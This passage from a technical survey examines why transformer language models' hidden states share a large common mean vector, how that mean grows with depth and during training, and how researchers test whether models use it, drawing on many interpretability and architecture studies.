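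Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models. Removing a deep layer barely lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and sometimes raised them. BERT-Large normalizes after each addition instead of before each block, and its score fell most when they removed deep layers, though they tested it on a different task. They then found the same contrast between two small Llama models trained to differ only in where they normalize, which is better evidence that the placement of normalization matters.

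They also derive that variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth, assuming that hidden states average to zero and are independent of the weights. The first assumption fails when the mean μ is large, so these bounds are only a rough guide to real models.

"Variance" has a different meaning in much of this work than in the definition of γ. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) computes the variance of the entries within each token's hidden state, then averages over tokens. The result is close to the squared norm divided by the number of entries, so it measures the length of the hidden states rather than the spread between tokens.

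Muhtar and colleagues trained models with 12 to 32 layers, keeping the width fixed. They calculated a usefulness score for each model, defined as the share of layers that raise the loss by more than 10% when replaced with their best linear approximation. The score fell from 0.75 in the shallowest model to 0.53 in the deepest, although the deepest model still predicted text best. Weight decay and longer texts were associated with slower variance growth and more effective layers. The same was true of two common ways of reducing computation: sharing attention keys and values between heads, and activating only some feed-forward "experts" for each token.

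### Designs that limit growth

Sun, Song and colleagues propose multiplying the normalized input at layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so deeper blocks receive smaller inputs. This slowed the growth of the norms and lowered the training loss in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the method didn't increase the use of later layers on any of three measures.

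*LayerRoPE* (2026) even reports gains from a method that increases the growth. Its 1.3-billion-parameter model ended with 4 times the variance of an ordinary pre-normalized model (about twice the norm) and 14 times the variance produced by the 1/√ℓ method. The model shrinks each block's input but learns to amplify the block's output. A large norm alone is therefore not evidence that late layers are wasted, because they can remain effective if their outputs grow enough.

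Other designs reset the scale. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) runs ordinary pre-normalized layers within each group of layers but normalizes the sum between groups. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI replaces the running sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the token and add up to 1. Such an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. A cheaper version, in terms of computation, sums outputs within groups of layers and averages across groups. In a 48-billion-parameter model, the Kimi Team found that layer outputs grew within each group and then reset, instead of growing throughout the model.

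According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3 uses this design, with 93 layers in 8 groups. In such a model, a growth rate measured across a group boundary is misleading, and a vector written by an early layer persists only as much as later layers weight it.

### Separating length from the mean's share

As a hidden state's norm grows, μ can make up a larger, smaller or unchanged share of it. The table starts with the earlier example, where ‖μ‖ = 30 and ‖σ‖ = 20, and shows three ways the root-mean-square norm can grow by a factor of 4.9.

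| Case | ‖μ‖ | ‖σ‖ | Root-mean-square norm | γ | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 30 | 20 | 36 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Both grow | 147 | 98 | 177 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Only μ grows | 176 | 20 | 177 | 8.8 | 0.99 |
| Only the spread grows | 30 | 174 | 177 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

If blocks added only token-specific content that averaged to zero across tokens, μ would stay the same length and the average cosine would fall toward zero as the norm grew. Ethayarajh found an average cosine of about 0.6 in GPT-2 from layer 2 to layer 8, even though the norm rises over those layers. μ must therefore have grown roughly in proportion to the spread, so blocks in the middle of the network keep adding to it.

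To plot both kinds of change, we record the residual stream at every layer before any normalization, using the same tokens throughout and leaving out padding and first tokens. We then compute the median norm, ‖μ‖ and ‖σ‖ at each layer and plot all three against depth, with a logarithmic vertical axis. A straight line represents constant percentage growth per layer. The vertical gap between the lines for ‖μ‖ and ‖σ‖ is the logarithm of γ, so parallel lines mean the mean's share is constant. A second plot should show the average cosine at each layer, since a few tokens with very large norms can inflate ‖σ‖.

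### Comparing layers and choosing intervention sizes

Dividing every hidden state by the median norm at its layer puts layers on a similar scale before they are compared or combined. Without this step, a layer with 4.9 times the norm of another contributes about 24 times as much to any squared error. Because the division uses one number per layer, it doesn't change γ, the cosine similarities or the relative lengths of tokens within the layer. Normalizing each token separately, as some SAE training methods do, would erase the differences in length between tokens.

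One number describes the norms in a layer well if they are similar across tokens. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the norms of final tokens in eight models and found that, in the later layers, their standard deviation was at most 14.6% of their mean. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also found little variation in seven models, including Gemma, but *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. The first and third papers measured only final tokens, so their measurements miss the tokens with very large norms that often occur at the start of a text.

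Typical hidden-state norms differ greatly between models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) averaged the norms over all tokens of six prompts, then chose a range of steering strengths for each model.

| Model | Layer | Mean norm | Largest steering vector | Share of mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 1,577 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 772 | 400 | 52% |
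| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 35 | 10 | 29% |

A vector of norm 10 is therefore a large intervention in this Llama model but only 0.6% of the mean norm in Qwen.

Even the Qwen figure depends on which tokens the average includes. Adding a vector of norm 1,000 at right angles to a hidden state of norm 1,577 should lengthen it by 18%, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an increase of 57%. They attribute the gap to the tokens that the model generates, whose mean norm is only about 840. At that norm, the same vector should add about 56%. A few prompt tokens with very large norms could explain why the two averages differ. In a 20-token prompt, for example, a single token of norm 15,600 would raise the mean norm from 840 to 1,577 but hardly change the median.

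Steering strengths are easier to compare when they are fractions of the local norm. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) scales each steering direction to length 1, then multiplies it by a chosen fraction of the norm at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm instead, so a token with an extreme norm receives an equally extreme vector.

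*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) matched interventions in this way and found that a strength of 60 in Qwen had the same qualitative effects as a strength of 2 in Llama. The paper attributes Qwen's larger norms to storing its weights in 4 bits. But 4-bit weights approximate the originals and should barely change the norms, so the cause is more likely a difference between the models themselves.

When μ is long, a steering vector's fraction of the norm can still understate the size of the intervention. In the case where only μ grows, a vector with 10% of the norm has a length of about 18, while a token typically differs from the mean by 20. Also reporting the vector's length relative to ‖σ‖, with first tokens left out, shows how large the intervention is.

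## Tracing where the shared vector comes from

The residual stream is a sum, so μ at any layer is exactly the mean embedding plus the mean output of every earlier block. This decomposition shows which blocks contribute to μ, but not why training makes them do so. Researchers have proposed several causes, though much of their evidence comes from embedding tables, attention scores or centered data rather than from μ itself.

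### Splitting μ by block

After n layers, a token's hidden state is

x = e + a₁ + f₁ + … + aₙ + fₙ,

where e is the token's embedding, and aₖ and fₖ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer k. Averaging each term over the same set of tokens gives

μ = ē + ā₁ + f̄₁ + … + āₙ + f̄ₙ.

To compute these terms, we record each block's output just before the model adds it to the residual stream. Some models, such as Gemma 2, normalize the output first, so we have to record it after that step. GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position in the text, and the average of those vectors is one more term. The terms should add up to the directly measured μ, apart from rounding error.

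The term ē averages over tokens as they occur in the corpus, so common words count far more than rare ones. It can differ greatly from the plain average of the embedding table, which counts every vocabulary item once.

The dot product of each term with μ/‖μ‖ is the length the term contributes along μ. These projections add up to ‖μ‖, so dividing each by ‖μ‖ gives shares that add up to 100%. The table shows an invented two-layer model with two-dimensional hidden states, where μ = (6, 8) and ‖μ‖ = 10.

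| Term | Mean output | Norm | Projection on μ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Attention, layer 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2 | 20% |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 5 | 50% |
| Attention, layer 2 | (−2, −1) | 2.2 | −2 | −20% |
| Feed-forward, layer 2 | (2.6, 4.3) | 5.0 | 5 | 50% |

The two attention blocks have mean outputs of the same length, but one adds to μ and the other partly cancels it. The direction of μ can change with depth, so the shares need recomputing at each layer.

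A block's mean output can include a bias parameter, a constant that the block adds regardless of the text. We can read this constant from the weights and subtract it to find how much of the mean the block computes from its input. To split the mean of the normalized states among the blocks, we have to divide each block's output at each token by that token's normalization factor before averaging.

### The split in Phi-2

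In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) traced the mean through Phi-2, a 32-layer model from Microsoft, leaving out the first 16 positions of each text. The mean embedding has a norm of 0.42 and a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the mean at layer 30, so it contributes almost nothing to that later mean.

Every attention and feed-forward block through layer 27 contributes to μ. Their mean outputs have cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.77 with the layer-30 mean. Each mean output has a norm of only about 1 to 4, but they point in roughly the same direction, so ‖μ‖ grows from 8.7 at layer 2 to 51.1 at layer 28. The average norm of the hidden states grows from 25.9 to 131.9 over the same layers. The ratio of the two stays between 0.33 and 0.44, which implies an average cosine similarity between hidden states of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Phi-2 is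 therefore only mildly anisotropic, and a model with an average of 0.99 might build its mean differently.

Later blocks also keep writing along μ after the component from earlier layers is removed. Tuomi removed each hidden state's component along μ at layer 6. The states' cosine similarity with μ was still 0.16 below normal at layer 14 but recovered fully by layers 26 to 30.

The share of the mean that comes from bias parameters varies widely between models. Tuomi measured this share at the normalized input to the feed-forward blocks, counting the biases of earlier blocks and of LayerNorm.

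| Model | Share of the mean from bias parameters |
|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 41–47% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 10–32% |
| Pythia-410M | 52–84% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26–40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TinyLlama-1.1B, SmolLM2 | 0% |
| OPT-350M | −16% to −8% |

The models with a share of 0% have no such biases, so their blocks must compute the whole mean from their inputs. In OPT-350M, the biases point against the mean and partly cancel it.

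Block outputs in a Llama model may not align as they do in Phi-2. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers on different tokens, for layers 4 to 20, and found an average cosine similarity of −0.004. If a tenth of each output's length lay along one common direction, the average would be about 0.01. The layers' mean outputs must therefore be very short compared with their typical outputs, or point in different directions. Short mean outputs could still add up over many layers, and only the block-by-block split would show whether they do.

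### How the mean grows during training

Cao and colleagues tracked the mean μ during the training of Qwen3-0.6B on 100 billion tokens. Their ratio R, which compares ‖μ‖ with the root-mean-square norm of the states, generally rose during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Throughout training, μ also stayed nearly parallel to the top singular vector of the uncentered states, which is almost inevitable when R is large.

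The mean also reflects ordinary tokens rather than a few extreme ones. At the input to the feed-forward block in layer 27, late in training, nearly every token had a positive cosine similarity with μ, while similarities with the second singular vector were positive for some tokens and negative for others. If a few tokens with huge norms had produced μ, the other tokens' similarities with μ would have been similarly mixed.

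Cao and colleagues also measured R at successive points inside a layer. At an early checkpoint, both the attention and the feed-forward block increased R, and the feed-forward block also changed μ's direction considerably. At a late checkpoint, most of the increase came from the feed-forward block, while attention changed μ's direction more. These measurements can't replace the split by block, because R can rise either when μ gets longer or when the differences between tokens shrink.

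Early in training, the largest 0.1% of entries were large mainly because of differences between tokens. As the mean grew, it accounted for more of their squared size, reaching its 95% share in deep layers only late in training. Cao and colleagues explain this with a Gaussian model of each coordinate, which fits the centered data much better than the raw data. In this model, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 6 in absolute value on about two in a billion tokens if its mean is 0, but on about 2% of tokens if its mean is 4.

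Large entries are a problem for training in 4-bit precision because each small group of numbers shares one scale, so a single large entry leaves little precision for the rest. Storing the mean separately reduced the extra loss relative to 16-bit training from 2.70% to 1.19% in Qwen3-0.6B and from 1.03% to 0.81% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

These results show that training strengthens the mean in one small model, but not what drives the increase.

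### Offsets that exist before training

An untrained transformer can have a long μ, partly because some activation functions give mostly positive outputs. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input is a standard normal variable, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5, so two unrelated inputs to a wide random layer produce outputs with an average cosine similarity of 0.40²/0.5, or about 0.32. *Mind the Gap* (2022), a paper on models that combine images and text, proves that a wide random layer followed by ReLU is very likely to increase the cosine similarity between two inputs.

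The proof doesn't directly cover the feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen, which multiply the activation by a second signal that can be positive or negative. At random initialization, that product averages close to zero. But attention can also make hidden states more alike, because an untrained attention block averages over many positions, which preserves what they share and shrinks their differences. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that, in untrained transformers, the final hidden states of unrelated random sequences converge as they pass through more blocks.

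However, the initial offset doesn't simply survive training. In an untrained copy of Phi-2, the ratio of ‖μ‖ to the average norm rises from 0.54 at layer 2 to 0.78 at layer 28, so the trained model is less anisotropic than the untrained one. Tuomi also followed the training of Pythia-410M, where the constant part of the feed-forward blocks' output fell from 40% to 15% of the output's mean square within 128 steps. Training may therefore destroy much of the original offset and then build another. That would be compatible with the rising R in Qwen3-0.6B, since the earliest checkpoint Cao and colleagues show is from step 10,000.

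### Adam and the output embeddings

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show that Gao and colleagues' rare-word explanation for the offset in embedding tables is incomplete. At each prediction, the model computes a score for token i as eᵢ·h, where eᵢ is the token's output embedding and h is the final hidden state. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Gradient descent then moves eᵢ in proportion to

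(1 − pᵢ)h if token i is the correct one, and −pᵢh otherwise.

The probabilities add up to 1, so these pushes add up to zero. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore never moves the average of the embedding table, however many rare words it contains.

Most language models train with Adam instead, which divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens. Suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first word is correct. The pushes are 0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h, which sum to zero. If the last word is 100 times rarer than the others, Adam makes its push ten times larger relative to theirs, and the total becomes −0.9h.

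Coupled Adam removes this imbalance by giving every token in the embedding table the same divisor, the average over the vocabulary. The rest of the model still trains with ordinary Adam.

| Model and training data | Optimizer for embeddings | Norm of mean embedding | Divided by average embedding norm | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters, 20B tokens | Adam | 2.14 | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.11 | 0.03 | 2.97 |
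| | SGD | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| 2.6B parameters, 210B tokens | Adam | 0.96 | 0.41 | 2.131 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.49 | 0.14 | 2.129 |

Changing only the divisor removed almost all of the embedding table's shift in the small model, which is strong evidence that Adam causes it. About half of the shift remained in the larger model. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the remainder comes from weight tying, the use of one table for both input and output embeddings. Their proof that the pushes cancel covers only the output side, and a tied table also receives gradients through the input.

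Shifted embeddings don't necessarily cause shifted hidden states in the middle layers. If the model has separate input and output embedding tables, as Phi-2 does, the output embeddings never enter the residual stream. They could still influence it through the gradient that trains the earlier layers, but a shift that is the same for every token has no effect on that gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is the sum of pᵢeᵢ over the vocabulary, minus the embedding of the correct token. Adding a vector c to every embedding adds c to both terms, because the pᵢ sum to 1, so the difference doesn't change.

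The hidden states could instead influence the embeddings. Every push lies along the current h, so the pushes add up in one direction more easily if the final hidden states already share a mean. But with weight tying, the shifted table enters the residual stream as ē, and splitting μ by block shows how much of it comes from ē.

### Sharp self-attention

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, look for the cause in attention. An attention head scores how much one token should draw on another by taking the dot product of the first token's query vector and the second token's key vector, then converts the scores into weights with softmax. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favors sharp attention, in which a few positions receive most of the weight, and that this makes queries, keys and hidden states drift away from zero.

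In one study, researchers added a common vector of increasing length to random inputs of an untrained BERT block. Attention became sharper as the vector got longer, although a short vector had little effect. They then examined training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models trained from different random starting points. In almost every head, the mean query and the mean key came to point in similar or opposite directions during training, and attention became sharper over the same period.

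Anisotropy also appeared in models where rare words can't be the cause, including the character and byte models and the speech transformers. Every layer of the speech transformers tested had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Most of the convolutional image networks, which mostly lack self-attention, were close to isotropic, but so was the image transformer MiT. Another image transformer, ViT, had a low average cosine similarity in every layer.

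Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlation rather than cause. The mathematics of softmax also weakens their explanation. If we split each query and key into its mean and a remainder, the score becomes

(q̄ + q′)·(k̄ + k′) = q̄·k̄ + q′·k̄ + q̄·k′ + q′·k′.

For any one query, the first two terms are the same for every key. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so these terms don't affect the attention weights. The growing product of the mean query and mean key therefore can't sharpen attention in BERT, though in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, it can make attention depend on distance. The term q̄·k′ can sharpen attention by raising the scores of the same keys for every query, which would explain the result with the untrained block. But a head can get a mean query from its own bias parameter, without any offset in the hidden states.

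Machina and Mercer (2024) argue the opposite in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report that Machina and Mercer found large Pythia models to be more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to the absence of weight tying. But Schulte and Rügamer found a much higher average cosine in Pythia-6.9B than in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although none of the three ties its weights. Qwen3-8B doesn't tie its weights either, and it had one of the highest values that Holmström and colleagues measured. Untied weights therefore don't prevent a long μ. The low values for Llama and Mistral still support Machina and Mercer's main claim that strong anisotropy isn't inevitable.

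Tuomi tests the role of attention more directly by training a 160-million-parameter model with attention switched off. The mean of the input still came to supply about 99% of the feed-forward units' resting level, the same as in a matching model with attention. Each version was trained only once, and the experiment measured the units' reliance on the mean rather than γ. Even so, the result suggests that a model can build a useful shared mean without attention.

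### Token frequency and training gradients

Bernas and colleagues offer a geometric account that begins with frequent tokens. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between training checkpoints than those of rare tokens. The correlation between log frequency and a token's average distance from its central position was about −0.5 in these models, compared with −0.2 in one EuroBERT model and 0.1 in another.

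The account assumes that representations lie close to a smooth curved surface, at least locally. Within a small distance t of a point on the surface, a token's displacement from that point is mostly in the tangent plane, the flat space that touches the surface there, and its distance from the plane is proportional to t². The gradient of a weight matrix multiplies each input by an error signal, so directions with larger inputs receive larger updates. The ratio of updates outside the plane to updates within it is therefore proportional to t. The model then relies more on the tangent directions, which could strengthen their gradients further.

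To test this, Bernas and colleagues sampled checkpoints from the first and last 30% of training in ten models. They used the leading principal components of early hidden states as a stand-in for the tangent plane, then compared the squared gradient per dimension inside it with that in an equal number of directions outside it. Early in training, the gradient measure was often at least ten times as large inside as outside. This ratio usually fell later, for example from 20.6 to 1.6 at the last layer of EuroBERT-610M, though it rose from 225 to 419 in ModernCamemBERT's first layer.

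However, a large ratio is hard to avoid in this test. The hidden states vary most along the tangent directions, and the gradient is a sum of products of error signals with those same hidden states. Even random error signals would therefore give a ratio roughly equal to the ratio of the hidden states' variance inside the plane to their variance outside it. A comparison with outside directions of equal variance would be more informative, but the leading components have the most variance by definition.

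The account also concerns the spread around μ rather than μ itself, because Bernas and colleagues subtract the mean before computing both the components and the gradients. It could help explain why a few directions dominate the centered data. A related effect might strengthen an existing offset. Without centering, the gradient of a weight matrix contains an extra term, the sum of the error signals multiplied by μ, so a longer μ leads to larger updates to the weights applied to it. That could lead a model to use μ as a constant input, but tests on centered data can't show whether this happens.

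### Telling the accounts apart

These causes can act together, and their importance may differ between models and layers. For each cause, the table lists an observation that would be evidence that it contributes to a long μ at a particular middle layer.

| Proposed cause | Supporting observation |
|---|---|
| Adam's shift of the embeddings | Coupled Adam lowers γ at that layer, and ē supplies a large share of μ |
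| Sharp attention | γ stays small when the same model trains without attention |
| Random initialization | μ keeps its initial direction and length through early training |
| Token frequency | γ falls when the training text has more even token frequencies |

If a finished model has no saved checkpoints, we can measure only the share of ē. If that share is close to zero, as in Phi-2, shifted embeddings aren't directly supplying μ. If it is large, we still wouldn't know whether Adam caused the shift. For models with public checkpoints, such as Pythia, we can also test the initialization account by splitting μ at each checkpoint and checking whether the blocks that write it at the start still write it in the same direction later.

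The other tests require training models, but small ones are enough for a first answer. The most useful test would repeat Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's comparison and measure γ at every layer as well as in the embedding table. If Coupled Adam centers the table but leaves γ unchanged in the middle layers, the offsets in the table and in those layers have separate causes in that model.

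## Testing whether the shared vector carries information

Because μ is the same for every token, it carries no information about the input. It takes separate tests to find out whether the model uses μ as a constant, like a bias parameter, and whether differences between tokens along the mean direction carry information.

### Removing the constant or the variation

Let u = μ/‖μ‖, the unit vector in the mean direction. A hidden state x has the coordinate x·u along u, and this coordinate averages ‖μ‖ over tokens. The table shows three interventions applied to three tokens with coordinates 25, 30 and 35.

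| Intervention | New hidden state | New coordinates | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract μ | x − μ | −5, 0, 5 | The constant |
| Fix the coordinate at its average | x − (x·u − ‖μ‖)u | 30, 30, 30 | The variation |
| Project out the direction | x − (x·u)u | 0, 0, 0 | Both |

In each case, we change the hidden states at one layer, let the later layers run as usual and measure how much the prediction loss rises on held-out text. If subtracting μ raises the loss, later layers rely on the constant. If fixing the coordinate along μ raises it, they rely on differences between tokens along μ. Projecting out the direction can't distinguish between them. Each test also needs a control that changes the hidden states by the same amount in a random direction, because a large enough change in any direction raises the loss.

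We can also remove μ and compensate for its absence. Suppose a block multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Then

W(x − μ) + (b + Wμ) = Wx + b,

so subtracting μ from the input and adding Wμ to the bias leaves the output unchanged. Cao and colleagues use this identity in their method for 4-bit training. They multiply the centered inputs and the mean by the weights separately, then add the mean's product to every token's output, which makes training only 2.2% slower than ordinary 4-bit training.

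The identity applies to the normalized input to a block. No constant can exactly compensate for subtracting μ from the residual stream, because normalization divides μ by a different norm for each token. The compensated test should therefore subtract the mean of the normalized states. Any rise in loss then points to a coding mistake or rounding error. Without compensation, the rise in loss measures how much the block relies on the constant.

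Even a large rise doesn't prove that μ carries information. The later weights were trained with μ present, so they may fail without it even if a model trained without μ would predict just as well.

The first token needs separate treatment. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes removing a direction through which a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. The resulting rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) came from the first token. Leaving unchanged all tokens with more than ten times the median norm was less effective, and still left Gemma-2-27B with 2.61 times its normal perplexity. The same problem could arise with μ, although it is a different direction, so each test is worth running with and without changes to the first token.

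To find out what the coordinate x·u encodes, we can try to use it to predict each token's position, its frequency in the corpus or the entropy of the model's output (how widely the model spreads its prediction over the vocabulary). We should test these predictions on new documents and compare them with predictions from random directions and leading principal components. We should also repeat the analysis with x·u/‖x‖, since a longer hidden state has a larger coordinate even if its direction is the same. Position and entropy have to be separated because the model has little context for early tokens and so tends to make uncertain predictions there. If a prediction succeeds, the coordinate carries that information, and we can test whether the model uses it by holding the coordinate fixed.

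### Shared vectors in the output layer

A model's output layer contains two shared vectors with very different effects. In the earlier notation, the score (or logit) of vocabulary item i is eᵢ·h, with h taken after the final normalization. If m is the average output embedding, subtracting it from every embedding gives

(eᵢ − m)·h = eᵢ·h − m·h.

Every logit falls by the same amount, m·h. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that the probabilities, the loss and its gradients therefore stay the same.

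Subtracting the mean μ of the final hidden states instead gives

eᵢ·(h − μ) = eᵢ·h − eᵢ·μ.

The change now depends on the vocabulary item. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the probability of item i is proportional to exp(eᵢ·μ) × exp(eᵢ·(h − μ)). The first factor is the same in every context, so it works like a prior that favors some vocabulary items over others, and subtracting μ removes it.

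In the following example, "the", "cat" and "zebra" have embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), with h = (2, 1) and μ = (2, 0).

| | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, −1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 |
| Mean embedding subtracted | 1.33, 0.33, −1.67 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 |
| μ subtracted from h | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |

The mean embedding has no effect on the probabilities in exact arithmetic, but it can change them when a computer rounds the logits. Suppose one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The first item should have a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds its logit to 128, the probability falls to 0.091. A large m·h makes such errors more likely because it makes the logits large.

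Stollenwerk and colleagues tested centering the output embeddings after every training step on models with 16 to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates. For the largest model with separate input and output embeddings, the average loss across learning rates was 0.412 above the best loss. Centering reduced this excess to 0.061. The usual remedy, z-loss, which penalizes extreme values of the softmax denominator, reduced it to 0.109. In models with tied embeddings, centering also subtracts m from the input embeddings, so the rest of the computation no longer stays exactly the same.

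Subtracting the mean hidden state has different effects before and after the final normalization. With ‖μ‖ = 30 and ‖σ‖ = 20, subtracting μ before normalization reduces the typical norm from 36 to 20. Normalization then makes the remainder about 1.8 times as large as it would be without the subtraction, so predictions can lose their prior and also become more confident. Subtracting the mean after normalization, or keeping each token's original scale, removes only the prior.

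### Word frequency in the prediction head

GPT-2's final LayerNorm ends by adding a bias vector, which is one part of the mean of the final hidden states. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed this bias and averaged the model's predicted probabilities over many contexts. They then measured the KL divergence between this average and the word frequencies in the training corpus, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

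| GPT-2 model | Divergence with bias | Divergence without | Perplexity with bias | Perplexity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Without the bias, the models gave too little probability to common words and too much to rare ones. In GPT-2 small, the dot product of the bias with a word's embedding had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. A vector that contains nothing about the input can therefore strongly affect the output, although this one has much less effect in the larger models.

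Before BERT-base added the bias, its hidden states were almost at right angles to it, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. (Random vectors with 768 entries would average about 0.03.) This suggests that BERT's frequency prior comes mainly from the prediction head rather than from the shared vector in earlier layers.

Many newer models have no such bias, but they still encode word frequency. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a vector d whose dot products with the output embeddings best matched the logarithms of the token frequencies. They found one that reproduced the frequencies well in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. The final hidden state then splits into λd plus a remainder at right angles to d, and the probability of each token is proportional to

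(its frequency)^λ × (a factor that depends on the rest of the hidden state).

For example, if a comma is 100 times as common as the word "invited", λ = 0.5 gives the comma a tenfold advantage.

λ varies with the input, unlike a bias. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, it was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context became more informative. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and it rose again when they switched to a different article partway through. Position alone therefore doesn't explain the decline.

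Changing λ also changed the model's answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally solved 87.7% of 1,536 school math problems. Multiplying λ by 0.65 at every generated token raised this to about 89.5%, a net reduction of 14.3% in errors, while equally large changes in a random direction only lowered accuracy. In a test of nine models, the best setting beat the original in all nine, but significantly in only two. Picking the best of several settings tends to produce an apparent gain even if there is no real effect, so the gain may not be general.

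These results show that a coordinate along one fixed direction, d, can carry information that the model uses, but d isn't necessarily the direction of μ. The component of μ along d equals the average λ times the length of d. Dividing this component by ‖μ‖ gives the cosine similarity between μ and d, which would show how much of μ is a frequency prior.

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, examined the mean more directly, but in a recurrent model rather than a transformer. The mean state had a norm of 107, compared with 132 for a typical state. Passing the mean through the output layer gave the highest scores to common tokens such as the comma, "and" and "the". The scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with token frequency, so the mean reflected the frequencies only roughly.

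If the mean served only as a frequency prior, a bias in the output layer could replace it. Wang added such a bias to a smaller version of the model. The bias learned the same common tokens, but the mean state's norm fell by only 6%, which suggests that the mean also had some other role. However, training doesn't necessarily remove a redundant vector, and Wang didn't measure the loss after removing the mean.

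### Whether an offset preserves magnitude

Wang suggests that the mean may anchor the size of the state during RMSNorm. A more specific conjecture is that a shared offset lets the strength of a feature survive normalization. Suppose a hidden state contains only a feature f, a direction of length 1, multiplied by its strength. Dividing by the norm turns 0.5f and 5f into the same vector, so the next block can't distinguish a weak feature from a strong one. With an added offset of length 10 at right angles to f, the components along f become

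0.5/√(10² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.05 and 5/√(10² + 5²) ≈ 0.45.

The block now receives most of the original tenfold difference. (RMSNorm also multiplies both numbers by √d, which doesn't affect their ratio.)

This is only a conjecture about what the offset does in real models. A hidden state usually contains many features, and their combined length can preserve the strength of f in the same way, even if they point in different directions for different tokens. A shared offset also gives the block a known reference, because the offset's size after normalization shows how much the input has shrunk. The block could use this to recover the original norm.

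μ affects a normalized state in two ways, and we can test them separately. If r = x − μ, the normalized state is √d(μ + r)/‖μ + r‖. Removing μ from the numerator alone removes its effect as a bias and as a reference, but preserves each token's scale. Removing it from the denominator alone means dividing by ‖r‖, then multiplying all the states by one constant to restore their average length. If the offset preserves the relative strengths of features, removing it from the denominator should raise the loss.

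If models build an offset to cope with normalization, those trained without it should have a smaller γ. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with Dynamic Tanh, which replaces normalization with a function applied to each entry separately. A simple first check would be to compare γ in such a model with γ in an ordinary one trained on the same data.

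*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes instead that large coordinates act as rescaling factors. A large entry increases the norm, so normalization shrinks all the other entries. GPT-OSS has no massive activations, but some of its coordinates are still consistently large across inputs. If these coordinates adjust the scale for individual tokens, they have to vary. Fixing the coordinate along μ should then harm the model if μ includes them, but have little effect if μ is only a constant reference.

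### Massive activations as biases

The best-known evidence that models use constants concerns massive activations, which are hidden-state entries with extremely large values. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found up to four of them among the roughly 40,000 entries in a hidden state of Llama-2-7B. The largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, whatever the text. The researchers set these entries to zero in one experiment and to their average values in another, at the layer where the entries first appear.

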